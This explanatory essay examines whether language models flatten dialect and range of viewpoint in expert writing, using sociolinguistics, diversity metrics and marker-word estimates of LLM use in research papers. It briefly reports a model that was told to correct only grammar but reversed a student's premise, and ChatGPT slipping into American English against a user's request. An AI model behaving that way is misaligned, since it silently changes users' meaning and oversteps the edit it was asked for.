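# Do language models erase dialect and epistemic diversity in expert writing?

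## What would it mean for expert writing to lose its dialects or its range of viewpoints?

Many professionals who write in English now run their drafts through large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Scientists use them on papers, lawyers on briefs, and referees on peer reviews. Linguists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how this affects the diversity of professional English, and about whether losing variety in wording would also mean losing variety in thinking.

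*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) opens with an email request typical of Indian offices: "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest." After a model polishes it, it reads "Please complete the task & respond promptly." The basic request stays the same, but the edit removes "kindly" as a mark of respect across ranks, "do the needful" as an idiom for doing whatever the case requires, and "revert" in the sense of "reply". Arguably a little meaning is lost too, since "the needful", unlike "the task", leaves the recipient to judge what needs doing. The edit also makes the email clearer to some readers, such as someone in Ohio who would have taken "revert" to mean "go back to an earlier state".

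Few people write "do the needful" in a methods section, so the email is only a rough guide to writing in journals and courts. Discussing that writing requires defining some terms.

### Dialect, register, style and content

Expert writing is prose in which specialists report or judge work, such as research papers, peer reviews, legal briefs, clinical notes and policy reports. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes dialects, which depend on the region, nation, class or ethnicity of the people who use them, from registers, which depend on the situation. A surgeon in Lagos writes her operation notes in one register and a letter to her sister in another, and both may be in Nigerian English. In this sense a national English is a dialect, and the term doesn't imply that it is rustic or defective. Scholars call the established varieties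 World Englishes, each with its own norms. They call the belief that one variety is inherently more correct than the others standard language ideology.

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, explain register by function. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because the speakers are facing each other and taking turns. A news report has few of these because its author isn't addressing anyone in particular. Academic prose is also a register, which universities have to teach even to native speakers. They use "style" for habits that reflect the taste of an author or a period and have no such function. Physics papers avoid contractions as a matter of register, so language models didn't cause that. If physicists in Delhi stop writing differently from physicists in Boston, however, that may well be a loss of dialect.

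Nigerian academics can write in Nigerian English and an academic register at the same time, but a language model asked for the dialect can lose the register. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026) is a written discussion among scholars of World Englishes. One of them, Maria Kuteeva, asked ChatGPT to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English. The result was full of exaggerated features, such as "wahala" for "trouble", and Kuteeva judged that it no longer counted as academic writing. Christian Mair has similarly found that asking for Nigerian English produces a good deal of Nigerian Pidgin instead of the Nigerian Standard English that handbooks describe.

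Second-language writers' English can also carry traces of their first language. Japanese has no articles, and authors whose first language is Japanese tend to use fewer of them in English; German speakers tend to use more subordinate clauses. Utami and Sasano (2026) study such traces in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, where "L1" means first language. These traces differ from dialect. Indian English has a community of speakers who pass on its norms, whereas a trace of Japanese appears in English that someone learned as a foreign language, and some authors would be glad to lose it.

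Editors can often change a text's style without changing its content, meaning what it claims and the grounds it gives. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes a student's passage on self-driving cars which reasoned that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model instructed to correct only the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the premise. The model left the conclusion, that America is not ready for the cars, more or less unchanged, so the argument no longer makes sense.

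A writer's viewpoint includes more than the claims he or she makes. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) uses "perspective" to mean the beliefs, values and interpretive frameworks that a person's culture and experience shape. For an expert, the part that matters is what he or she considers a good question, a fair method or enough evidence. A community has epistemic diversity when its members bring different claims, methods, evidence and assumptions to a question.

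*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) distinguishes epistemic diversity from variety of style and variety of people. It uses an example from mathematics: mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes. If ten authors from ten countries each wrote up Euclid's proof in their local English, their papers would vary in dialect but share one idea, whereas a journal that printed all 200 proofs in identical prose would contain many ideas in a single dialect.

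### What a language model does with a draft

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. In Kuteeva's example, "benefit" is a likely word after "the study would". By continuing to predict likely words, the model produces "The study would benefit from a clearer articulation of the theoretical framework", which sounds like a referee but would fit almost any manuscript. Grieve and colleagues conclude about dialect that a model learns whatever varieties of a language its training text represents, even if nobody chose them or knows which they are.

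People use language models for writing in quite different ways. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, some participants asked for ideas or a critique of their essay, while others had the model finish an essay from their first paragraph or write the whole thing. Iker Erdocia, another of the scholars in Ugwuanyi and colleagues, says the tools help academics with paraphrase, translation, standard grammar and the vocabulary of a discipline. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that writing dominates work-related use, and according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, two-thirds of writing tasks involve changing text that the user supplied. How much of the content comes from the writer depends on the use. A chemist who drafts a paper in Portuguese and asks for a translation has supplied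 every claim in it, but the model supplies most of the claims when it writes a discussion section from a table of results.

### Four claims

The worry that chatbots flatten expert thought contains four claims, any of which could be true while another is false:

1. Prose by different experts is becoming more alike. The usual word for this is homogenization.
2. The convergence removes dialect, along with the traces of other native languages.
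3. Losing that variety of language narrows the range of viewpoints.
4. A narrower range of viewpoints makes a field worse at catching its own errors.

Sourati and colleagues argue that differences in expression reflect deeper cognitive and social differences, that models smooth away both, and that groups solve problems less well without these differences. The argument is plausible, but any of the three claims could be wrong.

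Expert prose could become more uniform without losing dialect if authors everywhere adopted the same few marker words (such as "delve" and "underscore", whose frequency jumped once authors began using language models) but kept their regional grammar. Expert prose could also have lost its dialects before language models arrived, leaving the models little to remove. Viewpoints can also survive the loss of dialect. A Kenyan epidemiologist whose paper reads as if it came from Boston may still be asking a question that researchers in Boston would not think to ask. If a language model's edits get her paper past a referee who would have rejected it for its English, the literature loses some dialect but gains a viewpoint. Erdocia accepts that the tools help early-career and multilingual researchers but remains agnostic about whether they democratize publishing.

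A field's error-correction can benefit from a narrower range of views. Many geologists once believed that the continents were fixed, and geology did not suffer when that view disappeared. The philosophical case for variety, which Kirsten and colleagues trace to Helen Longino among others, is that a mixed community can expose blind spots that a lone reasoner would miss. This is a reason to worry about narrowing when it produces correlated errors, where the remaining experts tend to be wrong on the same cases, but agreement alone does not show that this has happened.

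### How researchers measure variety

Convergence is the easiest of these things to count, and researchers count it in ways that need not agree.

Within-text diversity is the richness of vocabulary inside a single text. The traditional measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so it scores 0.8. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers the ratio. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), who apply the measure to 2.5 million papers in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, therefore slide a 50-word window along each paper and average the ratios. Scores of this kind show no obvious loss of diversity. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) reports that the vocabulary of scientific abstracts has grown faster since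 2023 than the earlier trend would predict. But a measure calculated on one text at a time cannot detect whether many authors have enriched their prose with the same words.

Measuring a loss of variety requires comparing texts. The simplest method scores every text on a feature of style, such as the share of words like "the" and "of", the number of contractions or the average sentence length, and measures how widely the scores vary. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) does this with 13 such markers and uses variance across them as a working definition of "voice". Homogenization is a decrease in this variation, which can happen even when the average stays the same.

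Pairwise distance compares texts two at a time and averages over the pairs. One version, the Jensen-Shannon distance, compares each paper's word frequencies with the average of the two. It is 0 when the frequencies match exactly and 1 when the papers have no words in common. Another version uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, *a* or *b*, and measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between the lists, *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|). Both versions mix style with topic, so two papers on the same protein will score as similar whoever wrote them. Boilerplate can also make papers look more alike, and Bekkerman and colleagues attribute much of the apparent convergence of biomedical papers to the standard licensing and contributor statements that now appear in them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) lists separate scores for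 embedding similarity, word overlap, vocabulary and the use of function words, so a reader can at least see which kind of similarity has changed.

Comparing each group's texts with a reference group, usually American English, shows whether they are moving toward it. Measures of scatter and distance don't show that direction. Groups can also converge somewhere other than the reference. Utami and Sasano found that European authors' use of grammatical articles dropped toward levels once typical of East Asian authors, which is convergence, but not toward American English.

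Finally, a researcher can train a classifier to guess an author's background and check whether its accuracy falls over time. Utami and Sasano trained theirs on 1,600 abstracts, 200 from each of eight language groups, and tested it on papers from three periods. Random guessing would be right one time in eight. If the classifier does well on old papers and badly on recent ones, native-language traces may have faded, or the classifier may simply fit older prose better. Utami and Sasano answer that its accuracy had already dropped on papers from 2016 to 2022, years that overlap with its training data, which is a reasonable but incomplete reply. The labels are also estimates, based on authors' names and affiliations. And because the eight groups include American and British English but no Indian or Nigerian English, a falling score is evidence about second-language traces but almost none about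 the surgeon in Lagos.

### An example in which the measures disagree

Suppose three doctors each sum up the same drug trial in nine words, and each then asks a model for something more polished.

| Doctor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ama | The drug is good and the price is good. | Our rigorous study underscores a notable and affordable benefit. |
| Ben | We did the trial and we did it twice. | Our rigorous study underscores a notable and replicable benefit. |
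| Chitra | This drug helps some people, this drug harms some. | Our rigorous study underscores a notable and variable benefit. |

Ama's original has six different words out of nine, a type-token ratio of 0.67. Ben's has seven (0.78) and Chitra's six (0.67), for an average of 0.70. After the polish, no sentence repeats a word, so all three score the maximum of 1. By this measure the doctors' prose has become richer, but the variance between their scores has fallen to zero.

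The pairwise distance between two doctors is the share of their combined vocabulary that only one of them uses. Before the polish, Ama and Ben have eleven different words between them and share two, "the" and "and", so their distance is 9/11, or 0.82. Ama and Chitra share only "drug", for a distance of 0.91, and Ben and Chitra share nothing, for a distance of 1. The average is 0.91. After the polish, every pair shares eight words out of ten, and the distance falls to 0.2, because the words the polish adds are new to each doctor but the same for all three.

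The same thing happens in real prose. Van Nuenen found that when three models rewrote personal stories, vocabulary diversity rose within the stories, but their styles became more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction, cites an earlier experiment in which ideas from a model improved individual short stories but made them more similar to one another.

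Chitra wrote that the drug harms some people, and nobody who reads "a notable and variable benefit" would learn that. Neither calculation captures this loss, because both count "harms" as one word among nine and give losing it no more weight than losing "this".

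## Was expert English already being standardized before 2022?

Supervisors, referees and copyeditors were polishing expert English long before chatbots, and they mostly pushed it in the same direction. The literature had already lost some of its variety by the time language models arrived.

### How one variety becomes the standard

In classical Greece, historians wrote in Ionic, tragedians in Attic and choral poets in Doric. Later a common Greek, essentially the dialect of Athens, replaced them all. The linguist Einar Haugen's *Dialect, Language, Nation* (1966) starts from this case and describes four steps by which a dialect becomes a standard language. A community, or the people who run it, selects a variety as the norm. Grammarians codify it by fixing its spelling, grammar and vocabulary. Writers elaborate it by extending it to subjects such as law or chemistry and coining words where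 it lacks them. Finally, enough people, or at least a small and influential group, have to accept it.

Haugen describes the goal of codification as "minimal variation in form" and the goal of elaboration as "maximal variation in function". An ideal standard would have one spelling for each word and one word for each meaning, yet would still suit uses as different as lullabies and patents. Haugen doubted that anyone could keep a language fixed for long. He also thought that choosing one variety as the norm gives the people who already speak it "a headstart in the race for power and position".

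A form doesn't have to be better than its alternatives to become standard. English speakers use both "you were" and "you was", and Milroy (2007) points out that standardization only requires one of them to be chosen. The choice depends on other things, such as who uses each form. James and Lesley Milroy had earlier described the motive for standardization as "intolerance of optional variability in language", a phrase that Joseph, Rutten and Vosters (2020), in *Dialect, language, nation: 50 years on*, single out as the Milroys' main addition to Haugen's work. On this view standardization is never finished, and teachers, editors and others have to keep enforcing it. Milroy adds that writing comes much closer to uniformity than speech does, so we should expect little dialect in journal articles to begin with.

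Rosina Lippi-Green, who studies accent discrimination in the United States, argues that schools, the media and the courts promote standard language ideology, which idealizes a spoken language that never varies. In *Standard Language Myth*, a chapter of her 1997 book *English with an Accent*, she uses a Merriam-Webster dictionary as her example. Its editors set out to list every pronunciation that educated speakers use, but few entries give three or more, and educated people's speech varies more than that. She concludes that the editors must have defined "educated" very narrowly.

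The linguist Braj Kachru sorted the world's Englishes into three circles. The Inner Circle includes countries such as Britain and the United States, where most people grow up speaking English. The Outer Circle includes former colonies such as India and Nigeria, which use English in schools, courts and government and have developed their own norms. In the Expanding Circle, which includes Japan and Brazil, people learn English as a foreign language and usually follow Inner Circle norms. Much of the dispute about scientific English is over whether Outer Circle authors may follow their own norms.

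### English in the journals

Early in the twentieth century, scientists used English, French and German about equally, according to *Bioinformatics in Español* (2026), and English became the common language only in the 1970s, helped by the postwar growth of universities and journals that used it. Joseph and colleagues distinguish engineered standardization, in which a group campaigns for a variety, from circumstantial standardization, in which a variety becomes standard as a by-product of other events. The rise of English in science looks mostly circumstantial, but its effects could still be harsh. The linguist John Swales compared English to a Tyrannosaurus rex devouring the other languages of scholarship. Suresh Canagarajah, who taught at the University of Jaffna during Sri Lanka's civil war, described how journals' routine demands, such as several clean copies on good paper, could shut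 out scholars there before anyone read their English.

*Some linguistic and pragmatic considerations affecting science reporting in English* (Kourilova-Urbanczik, 2012) reports that non-native speakers were writing roughly half of the papers in English-language journals by 2012, but the norms were still those of Inner Circle countries such as the US and Britain. Elsevier's standard guide for authors has long asked for good English in either American or British usage, but not a mixture of the two, and it offers no Indian or Nigerian option. Other journals have gone further. *Language Barriers in Organismal Biology* cites submission guidelines stating that manuscripts in "poor" or "non-native" English will be rejected.

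Arenas-Castro, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2024) read the author guidelines of 736 biology journals in late 2021 for *Academic publishing requires linguistically inclusive policies*. Two journals said they would not reject a paper solely for its English, while 58% pointed authors to commercial editing services. Of the 262 editors-in-chief who answered a survey, 6% said their journal told reviewers not to judge a manuscript on its English alone. Nearly half said their journal offered free English editing, but only 1% of the guidelines mentioned editing or mentoring of any depth. Arenas-Castro and colleagues suspect that the editors had a looser idea of what counts as editing support.

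The pressure went beyond grammar. Most empirical papers follow a fixed order of introduction, methods, results and discussion. Swales showed that even within the introduction, authors tend to make the same three moves. They claim that a topic matters, point to a gap and offer to fill it. Kourilova-Urbanczik, writing to help colleagues at the Slovak Academy of Sciences and elsewhere, says non-native authors disappoint referees in areas that include politeness, the order of information and the use of words like "may" and "might". These words affect how strongly an author commits to a claim, so this advice already touched content as well as register.

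### What the standard cost

*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 survey of 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. It compares native English speakers with researchers from countries of moderate English proficiency (Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine) and low proficiency (Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal). The time and rejection figures here are for people who had published one paper in English.

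| | Native speakers | Moderate proficiency | Low proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read an English paper | – | 46.6% | 90.8% |
| Extra time to write one | – | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Have had a paper rejected over its English | 14.4% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Often or always told to improve the English in revision | 3.4% | 42.5% | 42.6% |

Amano and colleagues estimate that a PhD student who is not a native English speaker can spend 19 more working days a year on reading alone. The writing gap disappears among senior researchers, perhaps because they improved, but Amano and colleagues suspect that many who struggled had already left research.

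The help researchers got with their English depended on what they could afford. Japanese researchers tended to pay professional editors, while those from countries with moderate English proficiency tended to ask a friend. Bangladeshi and Nepali researchers mostly did neither. Arenas-Castro and colleagues note that in poorer countries editing can cost half of a PhD student's average income. Machine translation was cheaper, and Utami and Sasano suspect that it began to erode native-language traces in computational linguistics around 2016. However, the environmental scientists reported using it relatively little in 2021.

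The survey relies on authors' memories, and an author who blames a rejection on language may be wrong about the referee's reasons. Amano and colleagues also put Nigeria in the same tier as Britain, because English is an official language in both. Their figures are therefore good evidence about second-language writers but offer little on whether Nigerian English itself puts an author at a disadvantage.

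### Do reviewers mark down the English or the science?

The applied linguist Ken Hyland argued in 2016 that "linguistic injustice" in publishing was a myth. He wrote that no direct evidence showed referees rejecting good work for its language, and that telling multilingual scholars the odds were against them might discourage them needlessly. Surveys can't settle this, because authors who write in a second language also tend to differ from native speakers in funding, training and many other ways.

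In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) prepared a standard and a non-standard version of four real abstracts on speech and language disorders, keeping the scientific content the same. To make the non-standard versions, one colleague translated the abstracts into Chinese, another translated them back, and the researchers then edited out any factual errors. "Bilingual children", for instance, became "bilingual child". Scholars in the field rated the scientific quality of each abstract on a five-point scale, knowing nothing about its author.

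In a survey by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, abstracts in non-standard English got lower ratings. The planned analysis gave a coefficient of −1.34 (p = .048) on a log-odds scale, which means that non-standard English cut the odds of scoring above any given point on the rating scale by about three quarters. That is a large effect, but the evidence for it is thin. Of 102 respondents, only 53 rated any abstract and 37 rated all four. A survey error also gave half of the participants all four abstracts in standard English, so only two abstracts appeared in both versions. The coefficient shrank to −0.94 (p = .184) when the researchers excluded people who hadn't finished, and to −0.72 (p = .209) when they analyzed only the two abstracts that appeared in both versions. One of those two did no worse in non-standard English.

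They call the results statistically inconclusive, which seems right. Every analysis pointed the same way, and a bias of this kind is plausible, but these data don't show how big it is. The researchers also didn't check whether raters understood both versions equally well. They deliberately made the English worse than that of most non-native scholars they had read, so the study didn't test how raters would judge a fluent abstract in Indian English.

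### The case for a shared standard

Some of the pressure to standardize is useful. Haugen observes that differences in language can't cause a misunderstanding if a writer and a reader share exactly the same code. Although *Bioinformatics in Español* is about bioinformatics training in Spanish, it notes that a single technical vocabulary lets researchers in different countries know that they mean the same thing. A shared language also lets researchers find each other's mistakes. If a toxicologist in Bratislava publishes in English instead of Slovak, thousands of colleagues could spot an error in her dosing, rather than a few dozen.

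This argument supports a shared language better than a narrow one. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues worried that a reader might take "the development of the tone" to mean one particular tone in a language, when the author meant tone in general. Deleting "the" prevents that misreading, but changing "you was" to "you were" doesn't help any reader. Editors who enforce an Inner Circle norm make both kinds of change, and an author can't easily ask for only the first.

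Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa, who study race and language in American schools, have a more radical objection. Teachers often tell students from racial minorities that mastering standard English will win them fair treatment. Flores and Rosa reply that listeners judge the speaker as well as the language, and can find one person's English deficient even when they admire the same words from someone else. If they are right, an author in Lagos can follow every convention of a Boston journal and still face suspicion.

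In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham tweeted that the word "delve" in an unsolicited email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. He had some grounds for this, since the word had become much more common. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) collects replies from Nigerians and others who were hurt by the tweet, though it hadn't mentioned Nigeria. They said that school had taught them to write this kind of formal English, and that teachers abroad already doubted that their work was their own.

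The experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues can't test this objection, since it hid the authors' identities. A better test would keep the text fixed and change the name on it. They cite a study in which American employers called back fewer applicants with names such as Lakisha or Jamal than applicants with identical résumés and names such as Emily or Greg. In another study they cite, scholars in some fields rated the same abstracts higher under men's names. So names can sway judgments of identical text, and wording probably can too. If so, better English would remove some of the penalty, but not all of it.

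### What language models change

Technology has standardized writing before. Joseph and colleagues cite an argument that German spelling converged in the sixteenth century largely because of changes in printing, with little help from grammarians. States usually then took over standardization through schools and official grammars. Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, emphasize that language models are not backed by a nation. Companies sell them worldwide, mostly for commercial reasons.

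Language models may also change written English faster than earlier pressures did. English took decades to displace French and German in science. In a large collection of online news, Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" stayed between 1.47 and 1.69 uses per million words from 2018 to 2022, then rose to 4.68 in 2023. The timing fits the spread of chatbots but doesn't prove that they caused the increase.

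The larger change may be in the price of editing. The Nepali ecologist who could neither pay an editor nor find a friend to check her paper can now get a fluent rewrite for free, and Amano and colleagues urged journals in 2023 to allow AI proofreading for this reason. AI proofreading would relieve her of a real burden, but it would also standardize the English of writers who had mostly gone without paid editing.

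Human editors also differed from one another. One supervisor hated the passive and another insisted on it, and the same person rarely edited papers from both Kathmandu and Kyoto. Now a few companies' models edit papers for authors in both cities, and the models' quirks reach all their users at once. This need not make writing uniform. Platzgummer and colleagues think it is still unclear how the models will affect variation within a language, since users may want tools they can adapt to their own way of writing, and companies have reason to sell them.

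Authors may accept a chatbot's changes without knowing what they are. A copyeditor normally marks the changes and adds a few queries, so the author can dispute them. A chatbot usually returns a clean new version, which the author has to compare with the original line by line to find the changes. Ugwuanyi reports Christian Mair's observation that ChatGPT often slips back into American English even after a user has asked it to keep to British English. A British author will probably notice the spelling "color" but is less likely to notice the phrase "different than".

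## How much expert writing now passes through a language model?

Authors rarely disclose that they used a language model. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, found disclosures in 0.81% of the 2025 astronomy papers they searched. Researchers therefore have to estimate actual use from the prose, mostly by counting words that models overuse.

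### Estimating use from marker words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) compared how often words appeared in 15 million biomedical abstracts with the frequencies predicted from earlier years, a method adapted from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. They found 379 style words, such as "potential" and "delves", that were far more common in 2024 than predicted. Nearly all the excess words of the pandemic years had been about a topic, like "respiratory". Most of those from 2024 were verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any subject, which suggests a change in how people write rather than in what they study.

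Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked for these 379 words in 1.2 million open-access papers. Their calculation for the word "these" has four steps:

1. Count the abstracts from December 2025 that contain "these" at least once. The share is 50%.
2. Fit a straight line to the word's frequency from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and extend it to December 2025. The line predicts 33%.
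3. Subtract. If models account for the surplus, they edited at least 17% of abstracts.
4. Correct for abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Without models, 67 abstracts in 100 would have lacked the word, and 17 of those 67 now have it, which is 25%. If authors used models equally often on the other 33, models edited at least 25% of all abstracts.

Let *q* be the observed share of abstracts that contain the word, *p* the predicted share, and *m* the share among model-edited abstracts. If models edited a fraction *β* of abstracts, then *q* = (1 − *β*)*p* + *βm*, so *β* = (*q* − *p*)/(*m* − *p*). Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1, so *β* is at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

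The fourth step assumes that authors who use models would otherwise have written "these" as often as everyone else. If they would have used it less, the 17% still holds but the 25% may be too high.

A single word gives a loose lower bound because many edited abstracts don't contain it. If models had edited half of all abstracts, and two-thirds of the edited ones contained "these", the word would appear in 50% of abstracts, as it actually does, but the formula would give only 25%. Suppose we instead count abstracts that contain at least one of several words, and that 80% of unedited abstracts and 98% of edited ones do. The observed share is then 89%, and the bound rises to 0.09/0.20, or 45%, close to the true half.

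The estimate depends heavily on which marker words are counted. The 200 rarest together give a lower bound of only 11% for December 2025, presumably because most edited abstracts contain none of them. A set with too many common words also fails, because almost every paper would contain one anyway, and a tiny error in the prediction then changes the result a lot. Holzwarth and colleagues tried a range of sets, discarded the unstable ones and kept the highest bound as their estimate. On simulated data, this method came within two percentage points of the true value, but the simulation treated the human baseline as known, and researchers have to guess it for real papers.

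### Biomedical papers by section and country

By this estimate, authors had used a model somewhere in 89% of the biomedical papers by December 2025, up from 19% for 2023 and 52% for 2024. But for a random 255-word excerpt from a paper, the December 2025 estimate was only 40%.

Excerpts of equal length also allow a fair comparison between sections, since a long section gives authors more chances to use a model. In December 2025 the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections, 67% for abstracts, 59% for introductions, 46% for Results and 32% for Methods. Authors interpret their findings and decide how strongly to state them in the Discussion, so a model's edits there could affect a paper's viewpoint more than edits to the Methods. Part of the gap may come from the method of estimation, because a list of reagents has few places for a word like "crucial" and a model's edits to it could go undetected.

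Holzwarth and colleagues also sorted papers by the country of the first author's institution. The table shows how many papers contained at least one of a fixed set of 251 marker words, and estimated language model use in 2025.

| | Papers with a marker word, 2022 | Papers with a marker word, 2025 | Estimated model use, 2025 | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% | 2 |
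| China | 75% | 97% | 82% | 2 |
| India | 86% | 96% | 69% | 5 |
| Germany | 90% | 96% | 53% | 4 |
| United States | 93% | 97% | 39% | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 28% | 7 |
| Majority native English-speaking countries | 92% | 96% | 37% | 3 |
| All other countries | 79% | 95% | 72% | 2 |

In 2022, authors outside the English-speaking countries used marker words much less often than authors in those countries, but by 2025 the two groups used them about equally often. This is a kind of convergence, though only in one set of words. The grouping is also crude, because it puts India with the countries where people learn English as a foreign language, and South Africa, where most people grow up speaking another language, with Britain.

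I would not rely on the British estimate of 28%, because it is very sensitive to the predicted share of papers that would contain a marker word without language models. The actual share was 95%, so the estimate implies a prediction of about 93%. A prediction of 92% would have given 38%, and one of 94% would have given 17%. Kobak and colleagues also suggest that native speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the unnatural words. The gap between South Korea and Britain is so large that some of it is probably real, but the true gap could be much smaller.

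Help with English can't explain all of the use either, because Korean scholars seem to use models when they write in Korean. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, applied the marker-word method to 398,296 Korean-language abstracts. The surplus of marker words appeared in late 2024, about a year later than in the English abstracts of the same articles. For 2026, Lee's lower bound was 33%, while Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator gave 72%. Such a large difference on the same abstracts is a good reason not to treat any of these percentages as exact.

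### Astronomy, and a problem with the baseline

Saad and Ting counted 38 marker words in 207,111 astronomy papers, adjusting for each paper's length. They used papers from before 2020 to measure how often astronomers use these words unaided, and 392 papers whose authors declared using a model to measure how often the words appear in model-edited prose. They estimate that the share of papers with traces of a language model rose from 20% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026.

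The 2025 estimate of 54% has a statistical margin of 8 points either way, but its assumptions could change it by more. Marker words were already becoming more common before 2020, and the estimate assumes that this drift continued. If it stopped in 2020, the figure could be as much as 26 points higher. If authors who declare their use of a language model write twice as many marker words as those who don't declare it, the estimate rises by 22 points. The lowest result from any variant of the analysis was 36%. The 2026 estimate has an interval of 77% to 95%, but it depends more heavily on the declared papers because the difference in marker-word use is shrinking. Edited papers used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 and only 1.5 times by 2026.

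Saad and Ting also found a flaw in the method that produced the 89%. They ran the same calculation on astronomy papers with ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which should show no use of models. The neutral words gave 51%, more than the 47% from the real marker words. This happened because astronomy papers have grown longer, and any word is more likely to appear at least once in a longer text. The median paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025.

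If biomedical papers grew in the same way, 89% is too high. The 67% for abstracts is safer, since abstracts are all roughly the same length, and a paper counts as edited if its abstract was. It also fits a Wiley survey, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, in which over 70% of researchers who responded in mid-2025 said they used models for help with writing. I think models had worked on about two-thirds of biomedical papers by the end of 2025, and possibly many more.

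### Why the estimates for 2024 were lower

Kobak and colleagues estimated that models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, estimated about 10% of all papers from that year. Holzwarth and colleagues now estimate 31% for biomedical abstracts in 2024. Their figure is higher than 13.5% mainly because Kobak and colleagues stopped at the third step above, the subtraction, which leaves out abstracts that would have contained a marker word anyway. Kobak and colleagues said at the time that 13.5% was a lower bound and that the true share was probably above 30%.

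Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, estimated the share of sentences in abstracts that a model had substantially altered. They had a model write paragraphs from outlines of real ones, compared the word frequencies with those of human prose, and estimated what mixture of the two would produce the abstracts they saw. By September 2024 the share was 22.5% in computer science, 8.9% in the Nature group's journals and 7.7% in mathematics. Having a model proofread some abstracts raised the estimate by only about one point, so the method would hardly detect an author who used a chatbot to fix the grammar. The 22.5% figure is therefore too low as a share of papers that a model touched, but may be a fair estimate of the share of rewritten sentences. The result also depends on the prompt given to the model. Two teams that used this approach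 on computer science abstracts from early 2024 got 18% and 35%.

### Polishing or drafting?

The marker-word estimates count an author who had a model tidy one paragraph the same as an author who had it draft the paper. Almost all the astronomers who declared using a model said they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing. Other evidence suggests heavier use is common.

Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, trained classifiers to distinguish human passages, human passages polished by a model, and passages generated by a model. They ran the classifiers on recent papers from the preprint server arXiv. The share of passages labelled as polished never exceeded 1.1% in any month, while the share labelled as generated reached 31.1%. The classifiers often mistake polished prose for human prose, so the 1.1% is surely too low. In tests on the researchers' own passages, however,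 the classifiers almost never mistook polished prose for generated prose. Lee reached a similar conclusion by having models polish Korean abstracts. Polishing could not reproduce the vocabulary of 2026, no matter how many authors were assumed to be doing it. Neither study shows the effect of polishing a passage repeatedly, as real authors may do.

Mathematicians took up models late but are catching up. With a classifier that sorts passages only into human and generated, Huang and colleagues flagged 23.1% of prose passages and 17.6% of proofs in mathematics papers from August 2026, compared with almost none before 2023. The share of papers with at least one flagged passage must be higher. Detector readings can also vary sharply over a few months. *MELD* (2026), which introduces another detector, reports that the flagged share of arXiv's artificial intelligence papers fell from 47% in January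 to 30% in June 2026. The drop seems more likely to come from newer models or more careful authors making generated text harder to spot than from researchers in that field using models less.

People's habits can bias the marker-word estimates in either direction. Some people pick up words that models use often, which inflates the estimates, while others avoid words that have become notorious, such as "delve", which lowers them. Kobak and colleagues think that copying has a much smaller and slower effect than direct editing, and Lee offers some support for this. If Korean authors were picking up new words one at a time, the new words and the old plain ones should mix within an abstract, but in 2026 they mostly didn't. An older verb for "examine" appeared in 12.7% of abstracts without the new markers and 7.3% of abstracts with them, which looks more like whole texts changing register at once.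 However, authors who adopted the entire style by hand would produce the same pattern.

### Law, medicine, government and journalism

The evidence is thinner for expert writing other than research papers. Most of it comes from detectors, which flag passages that read as machine-written and tend to miss light editing by a model.

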